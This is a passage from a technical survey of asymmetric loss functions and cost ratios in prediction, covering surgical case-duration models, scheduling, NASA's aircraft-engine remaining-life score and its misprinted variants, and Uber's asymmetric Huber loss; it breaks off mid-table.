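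*Costs, Charges, and Revenue of Hospital Operating Rooms in California* (Ashrafi, Maggard-Gibbons and Childers, 2026) found that the average cost had risen to $57.71 per minute by fiscal 2022. The hospitals charged $295 per minute and received $66, so using the charge as the cost overstates it about fivefold.

These figures don't measure the cost of a prediction error. In 2014, 44 per cent of the inpatient cost was indirect, and a hospital pays most of that whether or not a room runs late. In an interview about the 2018 study, *Labor Costs Account For Largest Percentage of Operating Room Expenses*, the researchers warned that saving a minute may save much less than the average cost per minute. Wages made up only $10 of the $37, so a minute of overtime at time and a half would add about $15 in wages. An idle minute adds nothing to the payroll. It costs the hospital money only if the room could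 have held another operation, and a 20-minute gap is seldom long enough for one.

The assumed price of overtime can affect the estimated savings more than the prediction does. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) values the overtime saved by its scheduling method at $0.28 million, $0.75 million or $1 million a year, depending on whether a minute costs $22, $60 or $80. All three figures are for roughly the same 12,500 minutes of overtime. Unit errors can also make the price itself unclear. *Development of Predictive Model of Surgical Case Durations Using Machine Learning Approach* (Park, Roh and colleagues, 2025) gives overtime pay as both $650 per hour and $22 per minute, although $650 per hour is about $11 per minute.

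Only the cost ratio matters for choosing a prediction. Staffing studies usually compare overtime pay with regular pay, which gives a ratio between 1.5 and 2. Olivares and colleagues cite a study that put it at 1.75 for two university hospitals. At that ratio, the newsvendor formula gives the 0.64 quantile, a little above the median.

### The Duke model

Schedulers at Duke University Health System now consult a model trained with a customised loss. *Development, deployment, and implementation of a machine learning surgical case length prediction* (Zaribafzadeh, Webster and colleagues, 2023) reports training it on 80,595 elective operations from 2021 and testing it on 27,303 from the first four months of 2022. The cases came from 20 surgical services at 12 locations. The model predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room, using only information available when the surgeon books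 the case.

Like Acela, it uses gradient-boosted trees. The inputs include the patient's age, the type of anaesthesia, the surgeon's own estimate and a billing measure of how much work the procedures involve. The first version also had a separate input for each of 643 surgeons. The second version replaced these with the median and standard deviation of the durations of similar past cases. The program first looks for cases with the same surgeon, main procedure, number of procedures and range of workload. If there are none, it drops one condition at a time until it finds a match.

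Both versions minimised mean squared logarithmic error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ln(1+x_i)-\ln(1+Y_i)\bigr]^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the prediction and $Y_i$ the actual duration. For a lognormal duration, this loss rewards a prediction very close to the median.

The third version added two parameters to the loss, $C_1$ for cases of up to 30 minutes and $C_2$ for longer ones, each between 0.9 and 1.1. A search program chose the values that gave a low logarithmic error and a small difference between overprediction and underprediction. The article describes this change in words, without the modified formula, so readers cannot reproduce the loss from it.

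The missing formula matters because the parameters depend on the length of the case, not on whether the prediction is too long or too short. If they multiply the penalty, they barely affect the best prediction for a three-hour operation, because multiplying a penalty by a constant doesn't change which prediction minimizes it. If they multiply the duration inside the logarithm, they can change every prediction by up to about 10 per cent.

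Zaribafzadeh and colleagues counted a case as underpredicted or overpredicted only if the prediction missed the actual duration by more than 20 per cent. The schedulers' figures below cover both years, and the models' figures cover the 2022 test cases.

| Prediction | Underpredicted | Within 20% | Overpredicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedulers | about 40% | 44% | about 16% |
| Model with surgeons' identities | 16.4% | 57.0% | 26.6% |
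| Model with similar past cases | 17.6% | 57.8% | 24.6% |
| Same model, customised loss | 20.6% | 58.7% | 20.7% |

The customised loss made underprediction more common, although the article presents overtime and waiting as the main harms of the schedulers' estimates. Duke required balanced errors before adopting a model. It was particularly concerned about short outpatient cases, which the second version overpredicted 2.6 times as often as it underpredicted. Overpredicting many short cases can reduce the number of operations in a day and the hospital's revenue. That is a reasonable argument for fewer overpredictions of short cases, but it does not show that the two errors should be equally common across the hospital.

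Starting in August 2022, Duke told its schedulers to use the model but let them change its predictions. Over the next five months and 33,815 cases, the model underpredicted 11.2 percentage points less often than the schedulers did, overpredicted 5.3 points more often and fell within the 20 per cent band 5.9 points more often. The schedulers themselves underpredicted 4.3 points less often than they had earlier that year. Some of that improvement may have come from surgeons' offices entering procedure codes more carefully, as Duke had asked them to do.

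Room use hardly changed after adoption, falling by 0.36 per cent in outpatient rooms and 0.18 per cent in inpatient rooms compared with the three months before. Duke had a nursing shortage at the time, so this comparison doesn't show whether the model helped keep the rooms full.

The published overtime saving of about $79,000 comes from the 2022 test cases, before schedulers used the model. For operations that ended after regular hours, Zaribafzadeh and colleagues counted 538 fewer "over-time hours" with the model than with the schedulers' estimates. These are apparently the hours by which such operations outran their predictions. They then assumed two staff members per case at $73 an hour each:

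$$538\times2\times\$73=\$78{,}548.$$

However, a longer prediction reduces overtime only if a scheduler responds by moving a case or booking fewer. The calculation assumes that every hour of reduced underprediction avoids an hour of overtime, and it leaves out the cost of the additional idle time. In the five months of use, the corresponding difference was 31 hours, but by then many of the schedulers' estimates came from the model.

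### What "within 20 per cent" rewards

The 20 per cent band is slightly lopsided. A case counts as overpredicted when the prediction is more than 20 per cent above the actual duration, and as underpredicted when it is more than 20 per cent below, which means the operation ran more than 25 per cent longer than predicted.

Suppose that, given the model's inputs, durations are lognormal and their logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the model predicts the median, its predictions are too long as often as they are too short. The band nevertheless classifies 23.3 per cent of cases as overpredicted and 18.6 per cent as underpredicted, close to the results of Duke's second model. Much of the imbalance that Duke set out to correct may therefore have come from the measure.

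Lowering every prediction by 2 per cent equalises the two shares at 20.9 per cent, almost what the customised loss achieved, and maximises the share within the band. With linear costs, the same prediction would be optimal at a cost ratio of about 0.88, where an idle minute costs slightly more than a minute of overrun. A hospital that considers overtime twice as costly as idleness would therefore be choosing its model by a score that favours predictions below the median, when its own costs call for predictions above it.

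The band also doesn't reflect how many minutes a prediction is off by. A prediction counts as accurate if a six-hour operation runs 70 minutes past it, but as a miss if a 30-minute operation runs 7 minutes past it. Like any hit rate, the score doesn't show how far outside the band an error falls.

In *CPT to RVU conversion improves model performance*, an earlier Duke study of bowel and spinal surgery, Garside, Zaribafzadeh and colleagues (2021) found that schedulers underpredicted the length of 49.3 per cent of cases and overpredicted only 6.6 per cent. They point out that schedulers may underpredict deliberately, to avoid gaps and fit more operations into the day.

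The University of Pennsylvania's newer model is evaluated with measures in minutes. Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model*, trained it on 46,767 cases and tested it on 8,728 later ones. They predicted the time before, during and after the procedure separately and added the three predictions. This suits a model chosen by RMSE, because expected RMSE is lowest when each prediction is the mean, and the mean total time is the sum of the three means.

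The model reduced RMSE from 91.0 to 61.0 minutes and MAE from 51.8 to 39.6 minutes, compared with the estimates built into the hospital's records system. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in durations that the predictions account for, was 0.78, compared with 0.50 for the hospital's estimates. Rosenthal and colleagues also sorted errors into bands of 30 and 60 minutes on each side, keeping overpredictions separate from underpredictions. The share of cases underpredicted by more than an hour fell from 13.8 to 9.7 per cent. They chose RMSE to discourage very large errors, but it penalizes large overpredictions as heavily as underpredictions of the same size.

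All of these results concern accuracy. The hospital has started using the model, and Rosenthal and colleagues plan a separate study of waiting times, on-time starts and the number of operations. Park and colleagues also judged their model for a Seoul hospital only by its accuracy.

### Recovering the cost ratio from past decisions

Hospitals rarely write down how they value an overrun against an idle room, but their past reservations contain some evidence. If a planner reserves the time $Q$ that minimises expected cost, the newsvendor formula can be run backwards to find the cost ratio:

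$$r=\frac{F(Q)}{1-F(Q)}.$$

Olivares and colleagues applied this idea to 258 heart operations. The hospital reserved 338 minutes on average, but the operations took 367. About 60 per cent of single-procedure operations overran, as did 75 per cent of the fifth that involved several procedures. Overall, about 37 per cent finished in their reserved time, which gives a rough cost ratio of $0.37/0.63\approx0.59$.

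This rough calculation assumes that all operations have the same distribution and costs. Olivares and colleagues therefore first estimated a distribution for each case from the patient, the procedures and the surgeon, using a lognormal curve shifted to start at about 135 minutes. They then found where each reservation fell in the distribution for its case, and estimated how the implied cost ratio varied with the type of case.

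The researchers did this with two models of the planner. One assumes that planners choose optimally but know things about the costs that the researchers do not. The other assumes that planners aim for the optimum but miss it by random amounts. The median cost ratios were 0.56 and 0.64. Under both models, the hospital appeared to treat an idle minute as roughly 60 per cent more costly than a minute of overrun.

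That conclusion depends on the planners forecasting accurately. A planner who considers overruns serious but underestimates how long operations take can reserve the same time as one who forecasts correctly and considers overruns minor. Olivares and colleagues show that records of reserved and actual times are generally not enough to distinguish these explanations.

They therefore used evidence from other hospitals. If planners' forecasts were 20 per cent too short, as earlier research suggested, the average cost ratio would be about 2 instead of 0.6. If the ratio were really 1.75, the forecasts would have to be about 15 per cent too short.

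The forecasting explanation seems more likely. If the forecasts were accurate, the implied cost ratio for an operation with several procedures would be only about a sixth of the ratio for a similar operation with one. It is hard to see why overtime would matter so much less on the most complicated cases, but planners might easily underestimate how long those cases take. Surgeons also have a reason to give low estimates, since a shorter case is easier to fit into their allotted time. Emergency patients get a room quickly regardless of the estimate, and their operations overran less often, 54 per cent of the time compared with 64 per cent for the others. If a hospital trained a model on the recovered ratio of 0.6, the model could repeat the planners' underestimates.

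### How one delay becomes several

The heart surgeons had one room for 11.5 hours a day and rarely did two operations in a row, so the time reserved for one case had little effect on another. Most operating rooms hold several cases a day, and when one runs late, the next can start late.

Consider a room with three operations, each predicted to take 120 minutes, and 30 minutes of cleaning between them. They are due to start at 8:00, 10:30 and 13:00, and the shift ends at 15:00. Let $W_k$ be the delay at the start of operation $k$. If no operation can start before its scheduled time, then

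$$W_{k+1}=\max(0,\;W_k+Y_k-x_k).$$

An overrun adds to the delay of the next surgery. An early finish can absorb an existing delay, but any time left over is lost unless the next patient and team are ready early.

| Actual minutes | Next patient ready early? | Total patient waiting | Overtime | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 120, 120 | No | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 120, 120, 150 | No | 0 | 30 | 0 |
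| 90, 120, 120 | No | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 150, 90, 120 | No | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 90, 150, 120 | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90, 150, 120 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, one underprediction of 30 minutes delays the two later patients and keeps the staff late. The same error in the last operation of the day delays no other patients. The bottom three rows each contain one underprediction and one overprediction of 30 minutes, so MSE, MAE and quantile loss give them the same score. Their consequences range from no harm to half an hour each of waiting, overtime and idle time.

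When the day runs late, staff must also decide whether to start the last operation. *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes starting it only if the remaining time exceeds the newsvendor quantile of its predicted duration. When overtime costs twice as much as unused time, this is the two-thirds quantile, so at least two thirds of the operations that go ahead should finish without overtime.

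The rule can cancel too many operations. Suppose 100 minutes remain and the next operation has the lognormal duration from the earlier worked example, with a median of 100 minutes. The two-thirds quantile is 119 minutes, so the hospital would cancel the operation and leave the room idle for 100 minutes. Starting it would lead, on average, to 13 idle minutes and 21 minutes of overtime, which is equivalent to about 55 idle minutes when overtime counts double.

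The newsvendor formula gives the best slot length for an operation that will take place. Deciding whether to operate or cancel is a different problem. At the same two prices, starting this operation costs less than cancelling it whenever more than about 76 minutes remain, even without counting the harm of cancellation to the patient.

### Putting predictions into a scheduler

*Using Machine Learning to Predict-Then-Optimize Elective Orthopedic Surgery Scheduling* (Lex, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of surgery duration by the schedules they produced. The researchers trained neural networks on records of about 300,000 knee replacements and 197,000 hip replacements, then simulated two years of weekly schedules for a hospital with five operating rooms and 11 surgeons. The scheduling program penalised a minute of overtime twice as heavily as an unused minute.

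With one surgeon per room each day, schedules based on individual predictions had 300 to 500 fewer minutes of overtime a week than schedules based on the average duration of each operation type, or 12 to 20 fewer minutes per room per day. Unused time rose by 70 to 192 minutes a week, and the number of operations stayed close to 125 in most settings. In every setting, the schedules based on individual predictions are better overall if a minute of overtime is penalized more than about 0.4 times as much as a minute of unused time, so the result does not depend on the exact penalty assumed.

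The better schedules were still too full. They had about 1,000 minutes of overtime and 300 unused minutes a week, so the average room was scheduled for nearly half an hour too much work each day. Lex and colleagues gave the program a single predicted duration for each operation, with no margin for uncertainty. Since they weighted overtime twice as heavily as idle time, reserving more time for each operation might have improved the schedules further.

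When the program could assign surgeons to any room at any time, overtime rose to between 1,270 and 1,450 minutes a week and unused time roughly doubled. In theory, this arrangement should have been at least as good as the more restricted ones, but in the simulation a surgeon delayed in one room also arrived late in the next, so one underprediction disrupted both rooms.

Other schedulers take account of how uncertain each prediction is. *Improving ASP-based ORS Schedules through Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) sorts predictions into four levels of confidence before scheduling, and reports better room use and less overbooking than with statistical averages. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* gives each operation its own level of protection against an overrun. Protecting a highly variable operation takes more room time, so the program gives more protection to less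 variable ones. Its schedules performed better than those built on single durations, both when operations averaged 20 per cent longer than predicted and when they averaged 4 per cent shorter.

Evidence from working hospitals is scarcer. Zaribafzadeh and colleagues describe a trial by Strömblad and colleagues in which better predictions reduced patients' waiting without making surgeons wait longer. But Dexter, Fahy and Epstein (2026) note in *Percentages of Surgical Procedure Combinations That Were Performed Just Once or Twice* that researchers have published more than 100 articles on models of surgical duration in five years, while a systematic review comparing machine learning with older methods found no study that measured productivity.

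Greater accuracy can reduce the number of operations. Dexter and colleagues cite an earlier result in which halving the MAE, with no other change in management, lowered the number of cases per room per day by 1 per cent. With accurate predictions, schedulers can see that a long operation will not fit into the next available gap, so they book it for a later date. The simulations of joint replacements had a similar result. Given exact durations and a four-week waiting list, the program, whose objective did not reward treating more patients, nearly eliminated overtime and unused time but scheduled about 113 operations a week instead of 125.

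Rare procedures limit what a model can learn from past durations. Dexter and colleagues estimate that about 44 per cent of hospital cases in Florida involve a combination of procedures that the hospital performs only once or twice in a quarter. A list of two randomly chosen cases has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of these rare combinations. The researchers recommend combining the historical average with the surgeon's or scheduler's estimate, giving the estimate the weight of a few past cases. An estimate counted as three cases has a weight of 75 per cent in the prediction when the hospital has one past case and 20 per cent when it has twelve.

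Dexter and colleagues also warn against choosing models by MAE or percentage error, because durations partly depend on how managers run the day. A good manager assigns the fastest teams to rooms that are likely to run late and trainees to rooms with time to spare. This makes durations more variable and harder to predict, but gets more operations done.

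## Remaining life of aircraft engines

An aircraft engine's remaining useful life is the number of operating cycles, roughly flights, it can complete before reaching a safety limit. An airline wants to send the engine for maintenance shortly before that point. If the airline underpredicts the remaining life, it sends the engine to the workshop with usable flights left. Overprediction is the dangerous error because the engine may fail before its maintenance.

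The cost ratio is therefore below 1, and the newsvendor formula gives a quantile below the median. If a cycle of overprediction costs nine times as much as a cycle of underprediction, the best prediction is the 0.1 quantile, a life that nine engines in ten will exceed. Engineers often call an overprediction "late" and an underprediction "early", because the predicted failure comes after or before the real one. Some papers confuse the two terms, which affects their scores.

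Records of real failures are scarce. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2009), in *On Applying the Prognostic Performance Metrics*, point out that operators repair a machine once they expect it to fail, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Much of the research therefore uses simulated engines.

### NASA's simulated engines and the 2008 challenge

The best-known simulated data come from *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* by Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008). They made the airflow and efficiency of the modules in a thermodynamic model of a jet engine deteriorate exponentially from a random level of wear. A health index tracked the smallest of several operating margins, and the engine failed when the index reached zero. The output was a series of sensor readings for each cycle.

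NASA used these data for a contest at a 2008 conference on prognostics, the field that predicts when equipment will fail. Teams received full histories for 218 engines and histories that stopped before failure for another 218. They had to predict how many cycles each engine in the second group had left. NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge* describes the machine only as a complex engineered system, because the contest was meant to test methods that need no knowledge of the equipment. The organisers' question page, PHM Challenge (2008), explains that "failure" meant reaching a limit for safe operation, like a tyre worn down to its wear bars.

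The score uses $d$, the predicted life minus the actual life, which has the opposite sign to the error $e$ used earlier. The penalty for one engine is

$$
s(d)=
\begin{cases}
e^{-d/13}-1 & \text{if } d<0 \text{ (underprediction)},\\
e^{d/10}-1 & \text{if } d\ge 0 \text{ (overprediction)},
\end{cases}
$$

and a team's score is the sum over all engines. Lower is better, and perfect predictions score zero.

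| Size of error | Underprediction | Overprediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 1.16 | 1.72 | 1.5 |
| 20 cycles | 3.66 | 6.39 | 1.7 |
| 50 cycles | 45.8 | 147.4 | 3.2 |

One overprediction of 50 cycles adds as much penalty as about 86 overpredictions of 10 cycles. It would equal 25 of them under squared error and 5 under absolute error. The score's steepness influences the total more than its asymmetry, which is the feature people usually describe. Reducing a 50-cycle overprediction to 40 cycles would lower the total by 94 points. Replacing it with 10-cycle overpredictions on 50 other engines would lower the total by less, because those would add 86 points.

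### How far to shade a prediction

Suppose a forecaster knows that an engine's remaining life is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts $\mu-s$. The error $d$ is then normal with mean $-s$. Increasing $s$ lowers the expected penalty for overprediction and raises the one for underprediction, and the best $s$ is the point at which the two changes cancel:

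$$\tfrac{1}{10}\,E\bigl[e^{d/10}\,;\,d\ge0\bigr]=\tfrac{1}{13}\,E\bigl[e^{-d/13}\,;\,d<0\bigr],$$

where each expectation counts only the errors on its own side of zero. When $\sigma$ is 20 or more, nearly all of each exponential's average comes from that side anyway, so one can drop the restriction and use the standard formula for the average of the exponential of a normal variable. Taking logarithms and solving gives

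$$s\approx\frac{\ln 1.3+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{10^2}-\tfrac{1}{13^2}\right)\sigma^2}{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{13}}\approx1.5+0.0115\,\sigma^2.$$

The shift grows with the variance, as it does under linear-exponential loss. The table gives the exact solutions.

| Standard deviation | Best downward shift | Engines still overpredicted | Expected penalty without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
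| 10 cycles | 2.2 | 41% | 1.43 | 1.37 |
| 20 cycles | 6.0 | 38% | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| 40 cycles | 19.9 | 31% | 3,093 | 932 |

Shading the prediction towards a shorter life removes 70 per cent of the expected penalty when the engine's remaining life has a standard deviation of 40 cycles. It makes little difference for an engine near failure, whose remaining life the forecaster knows to within about 10 cycles.

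Ramasso and Saxena's 2014 review, *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, reports that the winning team used a cruder safeguard, capping its predictions to reduce the risk of large overpredictions. The organisers had changed the distribution of remaining lives in the final test set, partly to catch methods that relied on such caps.

### The constants and the cost of maintenance

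PHM Challenge gives the scoring constants 10 and 13 without deriving them from maintenance costs. NASA explains only that late predictions are penalized more because it is better to predict failure too soon than too late. Contestants could not check the constants against repair prices because the equipment's identity was hidden.

Judging by the shading table, the constants seem too lenient if overprediction is dangerous. With a standard deviation of 20 cycles, a forecaster who minimises the expected score still overpredicts 38 per cent of engines. If an airline scheduled maintenance for each engine's predicted last cycle, 38 per cent of the engines would reach the safety limit before their maintenance.

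A simple cost model makes the comparison more concrete. Suppose that reaching the limit before maintenance costs a fixed amount $K$, however far off the prediction was, and that each cycle of unused life costs $w$. The expected cost of scheduling maintenance at $x$ is $K F(x)+w\,E[\max(Y-x,0)]$, and it is lowest when

$$\frac{f(x)}{1-F(x)}=\frac{w}{K}.$$

The left side is the risk that an engine that has survived so far will fail in the next cycle. If an unplanned failure costs as much as 1,000 cycles of unused life and the standard deviation is 20 cycles, the airline should schedule maintenance 49 cycles before the mean. The NASA score's shift of 6 cycles would be right only if a failure cost as much as about 32 unused cycles. At a standard deviation of 40 cycles, the score's shift would be right only if a failure cost as much as 78 unused cycles, so the score doesn't imply a fixed cost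 of failure.

The exponential shape of the NASA score is hard to justify for a planned maintenance date, even though an airline can subtract its own safety margin from a prediction that scores well. Once an engine has reached its limit and come out of service, it makes little difference whether the prediction was 50 or 100 cycles too long, yet the penalty for the second error is about 150 times as large. The exponential penalty would make more sense if the airline kept flying the engine past its limit until the predicted date and the danger grew with every flight.

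A contest on the life of bearings in 2012 used a very different score. Fan, Liang and Zhang (2025), in *SARNet*, restate it in terms of the percentage error

$$E=100\times\frac{\text{actual life}-\text{predicted life}}{\text{actual life}},$$

and give each prediction a credit of

$$
A=
\begin{cases}
2^{-|E|/5} & \text{for an overprediction},\\
2^{-|E|/20} & \text{for an underprediction}.
\end{cases}
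$$

A perfect prediction earns 1. Credit falls to one half at an overprediction of 5 per cent or an underprediction of 20 per cent, so small overpredictions lose credit four times as fast as small underpredictions. The corresponding ratio for small errors under the NASA score is 1.3. Fan and colleagues do not derive the 5 and 20 per cent figures from maintenance costs either, and the two contests' ratios can't both be right for the same machine with the same costs.

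The bearing score also treats large errors in the opposite way to the NASA score. With 100 cycles left, overpredicting by 10 cycles loses 0.75 of a point and overpredicting by 50 loses 0.999. The penalty for the larger error is only a third greater, whereas under the NASA score it is 86 times as large. This prevents any single bearing from dominating the average, but it also gives a forecaster who is already far off almost no reason to improve.

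Percentage errors can become very large near the end of a bearing's life, when the actual remaining life is close to zero. In one test by Fan and colleagues, the predictions accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in remaining life, but their mean absolute percentage error was 661 per cent. An overprediction of 5 cycles earns half a point when 100 cycles remain and a thousandth of a point when 10 remain. Some increase in strictness is sensible because there is less time left to correct the prediction, but an error of a cycle or two at the very end may be too small to matter to any maintenance planner.

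### A few engines can decide the ranking

The NASA score is a sum over engines, so it grows with the number of engines. The contest's first test set had 218 engines and the final one had 435. Ramasso and Saxena list a best score of 512 on the first and 5,636 on the second, or an average penalty per engine of 2.3 and 13.0. The larger test set explains only a factor of two in this elevenfold increase. The rest comes from larger errors, to which the score is extremely sensitive. The average penalty rose more than fivefold even though the RMSE of the best entry less than doubled, from 12.4 to 23.4 cycles.

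The same sensitivity affects rankings. On the final test set, the tenth-place entry had a lower MSE (855) than the eighth- and ninth-place entries (1,000 and 1,078), but its false negative rate was 65 per cent, compared with 23 to 48 per cent for the other nine. A false negative in this field normally means an overprediction of remaining life, so the score probably penalised this entry for overpredicting too often, as intended.

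Other reversals are more likely to come from a few very bad predictions. NASA later released four more sets of simulated engines, FD001 to FD004, which researchers still use as standard tests. *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach to Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* (Imbert, Adewumi and Han, 2026) reports an average RMSE of 9.26 on the 100 test engines of FD001, the lowest in its comparison, and an average NASA score of 377. A rival model, ATCN, had a higher RMSE, 11.48, but a lower score, 194.

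If errors were normally distributed around zero, an RMSE of 11.48 would give an expected score of about 189 for 100 engines, almost exactly ATCN's score. An RMSE of 9.26 would give about 125, a third of the new model's reported 377. The new model must therefore have had either a tendency to overpredict or a few errors much larger than its RMSE suggests. A single overprediction of 50 cycles would add 147 points. An airline would want to know which engines raised the score and how the model failed on them, but the total doesn't show this.

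*FedCMAPSS* (Sorrenti, Pennisi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for training a shared model among organisations that keep their data private, shows a more extreme reversal. In the hardest task, each of 85 participants had data from only one engine. With one training method, a recurrent neural network had an RMSE of 40.0 and an average score of 4,310. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory, had a lower RMSE of 28.9 but an average score of 9,630, more than twice as high. A model can have a better NASA score despite much larger typical errors if most of them are underpredictions or if it avoids the most extreme ones.

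In some other tasks, the score varied so much between ten random splits of the data that Sorrenti and colleagues considered the average meaningless and reported only the standard deviation. They call this a significant limitation of the score and recommend looking for alternatives that are less sensitive to outliers.

The instability also makes the score risky to use for choosing a model's settings. Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, tuned five types of model in three ways, including once for the NASA score and once for $R^2$, which ranks models on a given data set exactly as MSE does. On the FD002 test engines, the models tuned for the NASA score had an average NASA score of 960, worse than the 796 for the models tuned for $R^2$. The search evaluated each setting on only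 39 validation engines, so one or two badly predicted engines could easily have determined the choice. On the other three sets of engines, tuning for the NASA score improved it by 3 to 13 per cent.

### Formulas with the sign reversed

Published definitions contain mistakes because the words "early" and "late" are confusing and because the error can be defined as predicted minus actual or the reverse. *Temporal Convolutional and Fusional Transformer Model with Bi-LSTM Encoder-Decoder* (Akbari Pour, Karimi and Mazloumi, 2025) correctly states that late predictions receive the heavier penalty, but its formula assigns $e^{-d/13}-1$ to overpredictions and $e^{-d/10}-1$ to underpredictions, where $d$ is again the predicted minus the actual life.

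Under that formula, overpredicting by 50 cycles adds a penalty of $-0.98$, which improves the total, while underpredicting by 50 cycles adds 147.4. A forecaster could approach the best possible score, $-1$ per engine, by predicting an extremely long remaining life for every engine.

Akbari Pour and colleagues trained their model on MSE, so the formula could have affected only its evaluation. They report a score of 261 on FD001 and compare their results with scores from other papers. Both the correct formula and the printed one can produce a positive total like this, so we can't tell from it whether the mistake is only in the text or also in the calculation. If the calculation is also wrong, the comparison is invalid because the other papers' scores measure something else.

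Swapping the 10 and the 13 is a milder mistake that produces no suspicious negative numbers but can still reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are perfect except on one engine, whose remaining life model A overpredicts by 50 cycles and model B underpredicts by 60. The correct scores are 147 for A and 100 for B. With the constants swapped, A scores 46 and B scores 402, so A appears almost nine times better even though its overprediction is the more dangerous error.

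Hakyemez and Gökhan print the correct formula but describe it backwards. They call negative values of $d$ late predictions and say these receive the steeper penalty, but in their formula negative values are underpredictions and receive the gentler one. Their scores are unaffected if their program follows the formula, but a reader who programs the score from the description would swap the two penalties.

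The mislabelling matters more for their main result. They report that optimising for $R^2$ and the NASA score together reduced "directional imbalance", the difference between the percentages of overpredictions and underpredictions, by a third on the simulated engines. They conclude that this would mean fewer unexpected breakdowns. But the measure is the same whichever error is more common, so a model can reduce its imbalance by overpredicting more engines. Perfect balance also isn't the best result under the NASA score. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 13 cycles, close to the RMSE of their models, the best forecaster under that score overpredicts about 40 per cent of engines and underpredicts about 60 per cent, an imbalance of 19 points.

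Imbert and colleagues print the formula without the "$-1$" in both halves. If they used this version to compute their scores, it would add exactly one point per engine. This wouldn't change the ranking of models they scored the same way, but it would make their results look worse than they are next to other papers' scores. On FD001 it would account for 100 of their 377 points, and the remaining 277 would still be well above ATCN's 194.

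Papers that use the right formula can still treat healthy engines differently. Researchers commonly cap the remaining lives in the training data at 125 cycles, because sensor readings show little sign of wear early in an engine's life. If they also cap the actual remaining lives in the test set, an engine with 180 cycles left counts as having 125, and a prediction of 125 has no penalty. Without the test cap, the same prediction has a penalty of 68 points.

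### When in the engine's life the error occurs

An overprediction of 10 cycles adds 1.72 to the NASA score whether the engine has 100 cycles left or 5. An airline can still correct the prediction from later sensor readings when 100 cycles remain, but may have no chance to act before the engine reaches its limit when only 5 remain. Sorrenti and colleagues noticed that their models tended to overestimate the remaining life slightly as engines approached failure.

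In 2009, Saxena and colleagues recommended following a model's predictions through the life of each machine, using four measures in turn:

- The prognostic horizon is the time between the first acceptably accurate prediction and the failure.
- Alpha-lambda performance checks whether, at a chosen point in the machine's life, the prediction is within a set percentage of the actual remaining life. The permitted error shrinks as failure approaches.
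- Relative accuracy expresses the error as a share of the remaining life.
- Convergence measures how quickly the predictions improve.

Suppose an engine fails at cycle 200. One model's predictions come within the permitted error at cycle 120 and another's at cycle 160, so their horizons are 80 and 40 cycles. If the workshop needs 50 cycles' notice, only the first model is useful, even if the second is more accurate at the end.

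Users have to choose the permitted error and when to check it. Saxena and colleagues advise basing these choices on how critical a failure is, how long a repair takes, and the costs of unscheduled repairs, damage and lost missions. This ties the evaluation to maintenance more closely than the constants 10 and 13 do. However, their definition permits the same error on both sides of the true value, so it doesn't reflect the greater danger of overprediction. A safety-conscious user would need a narrower limit above the true value than below it.

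A lucky prediction can also lengthen the horizon, because predictions sometimes enter the permitted range, leave it and return later. Saxena and colleagues considered counting only from the last entry, but recommended keeping the first and treating the jumps as a reason to improve the model. The last entry seems safer for a maintenance planner, because a model that was briefly right at cycle 120 and wrong at cycle 140 has not given 80 cycles of dependable warning.

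These measures need repeated predictions for the same machine. The 2008 contest required only one prediction per engine, so Ramasso and Saxena did not calculate the measures for its entries.

All four measures still compare predictions with a single observed failure. Saxena, Sankararaman and Goebel argue in *Performance Evaluation for Fleet-based and Unit-based Prognostic Methods* that this can be unfair. An engine's life depends on how hard the airline uses it after the prediction, so a sound method will appear inaccurate if it is given the wrong flight plan. A poor method can also appear accurate if it overestimates the present damage and underestimates how fast the damage grows. They suggest running the method again after the failure with the engine's actual usage to separate these effects. To judge the method's operational value, they would look at the results of maintenance decisions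 made with it, such as whether failures became less frequent.

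## Travel times told to customers, passengers and drivers

People often rely on the same predicted travel time even though errors affect them differently, so a single number can't be the best prediction for all of them. Uber uses predictions of its drivers' journeys to set fares, tell riders when their car will arrive and plan deliveries. Drivers facing a green light and drivers facing a red one use the same prediction of when the lights will change. Airlines offer passengers a posted flight time and use the same time to plan crews and gates.

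### Uber's asymmetric Huber loss

A routing engine, the software that finds the fastest route, estimates a journey's duration by adding up the expected times for each stretch of road. This leaves out much of what happens on a real trip, such as a driver choosing another route or looking for a parking space. *DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that Uber built to predict the error in the routing engine's estimate and correct for it.

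They trained it with an asymmetric version of Huber loss. With $e=Y-x$ as before, the ordinary Huber loss is

$$
\rho_\delta(e)=
\begin{cases}
\tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e|<\delta,\\
\delta|e|-\tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |e|\ge\delta.
\end{cases}
$$

Uber multiplied the Huber loss by $\omega$ for an overprediction and by $1-\omega$ for an underprediction. The penalty grows with the square of the error up to $\delta$ and linearly beyond it, which limits the influence of a few extreme trips. The ratio of the underprediction penalty to the overprediction penalty is $(1-\omega)/\omega$, so at $\omega=0.25$ an underprediction receives three times the penalty of an overprediction of the same size.

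The best prediction is an expectile when $\delta$ is very large and a quantile when $\delta$ is close to zero. The table shows the best predictions, in minutes, for a delivery whose duration is lognormal with a median of 30 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.4.

| | $\delta$ close to 0 | $\delta$ = 10 minutes | Very large $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega=0.5$ | 30.0 (median) | 30.5 | 32.5 (mean) |
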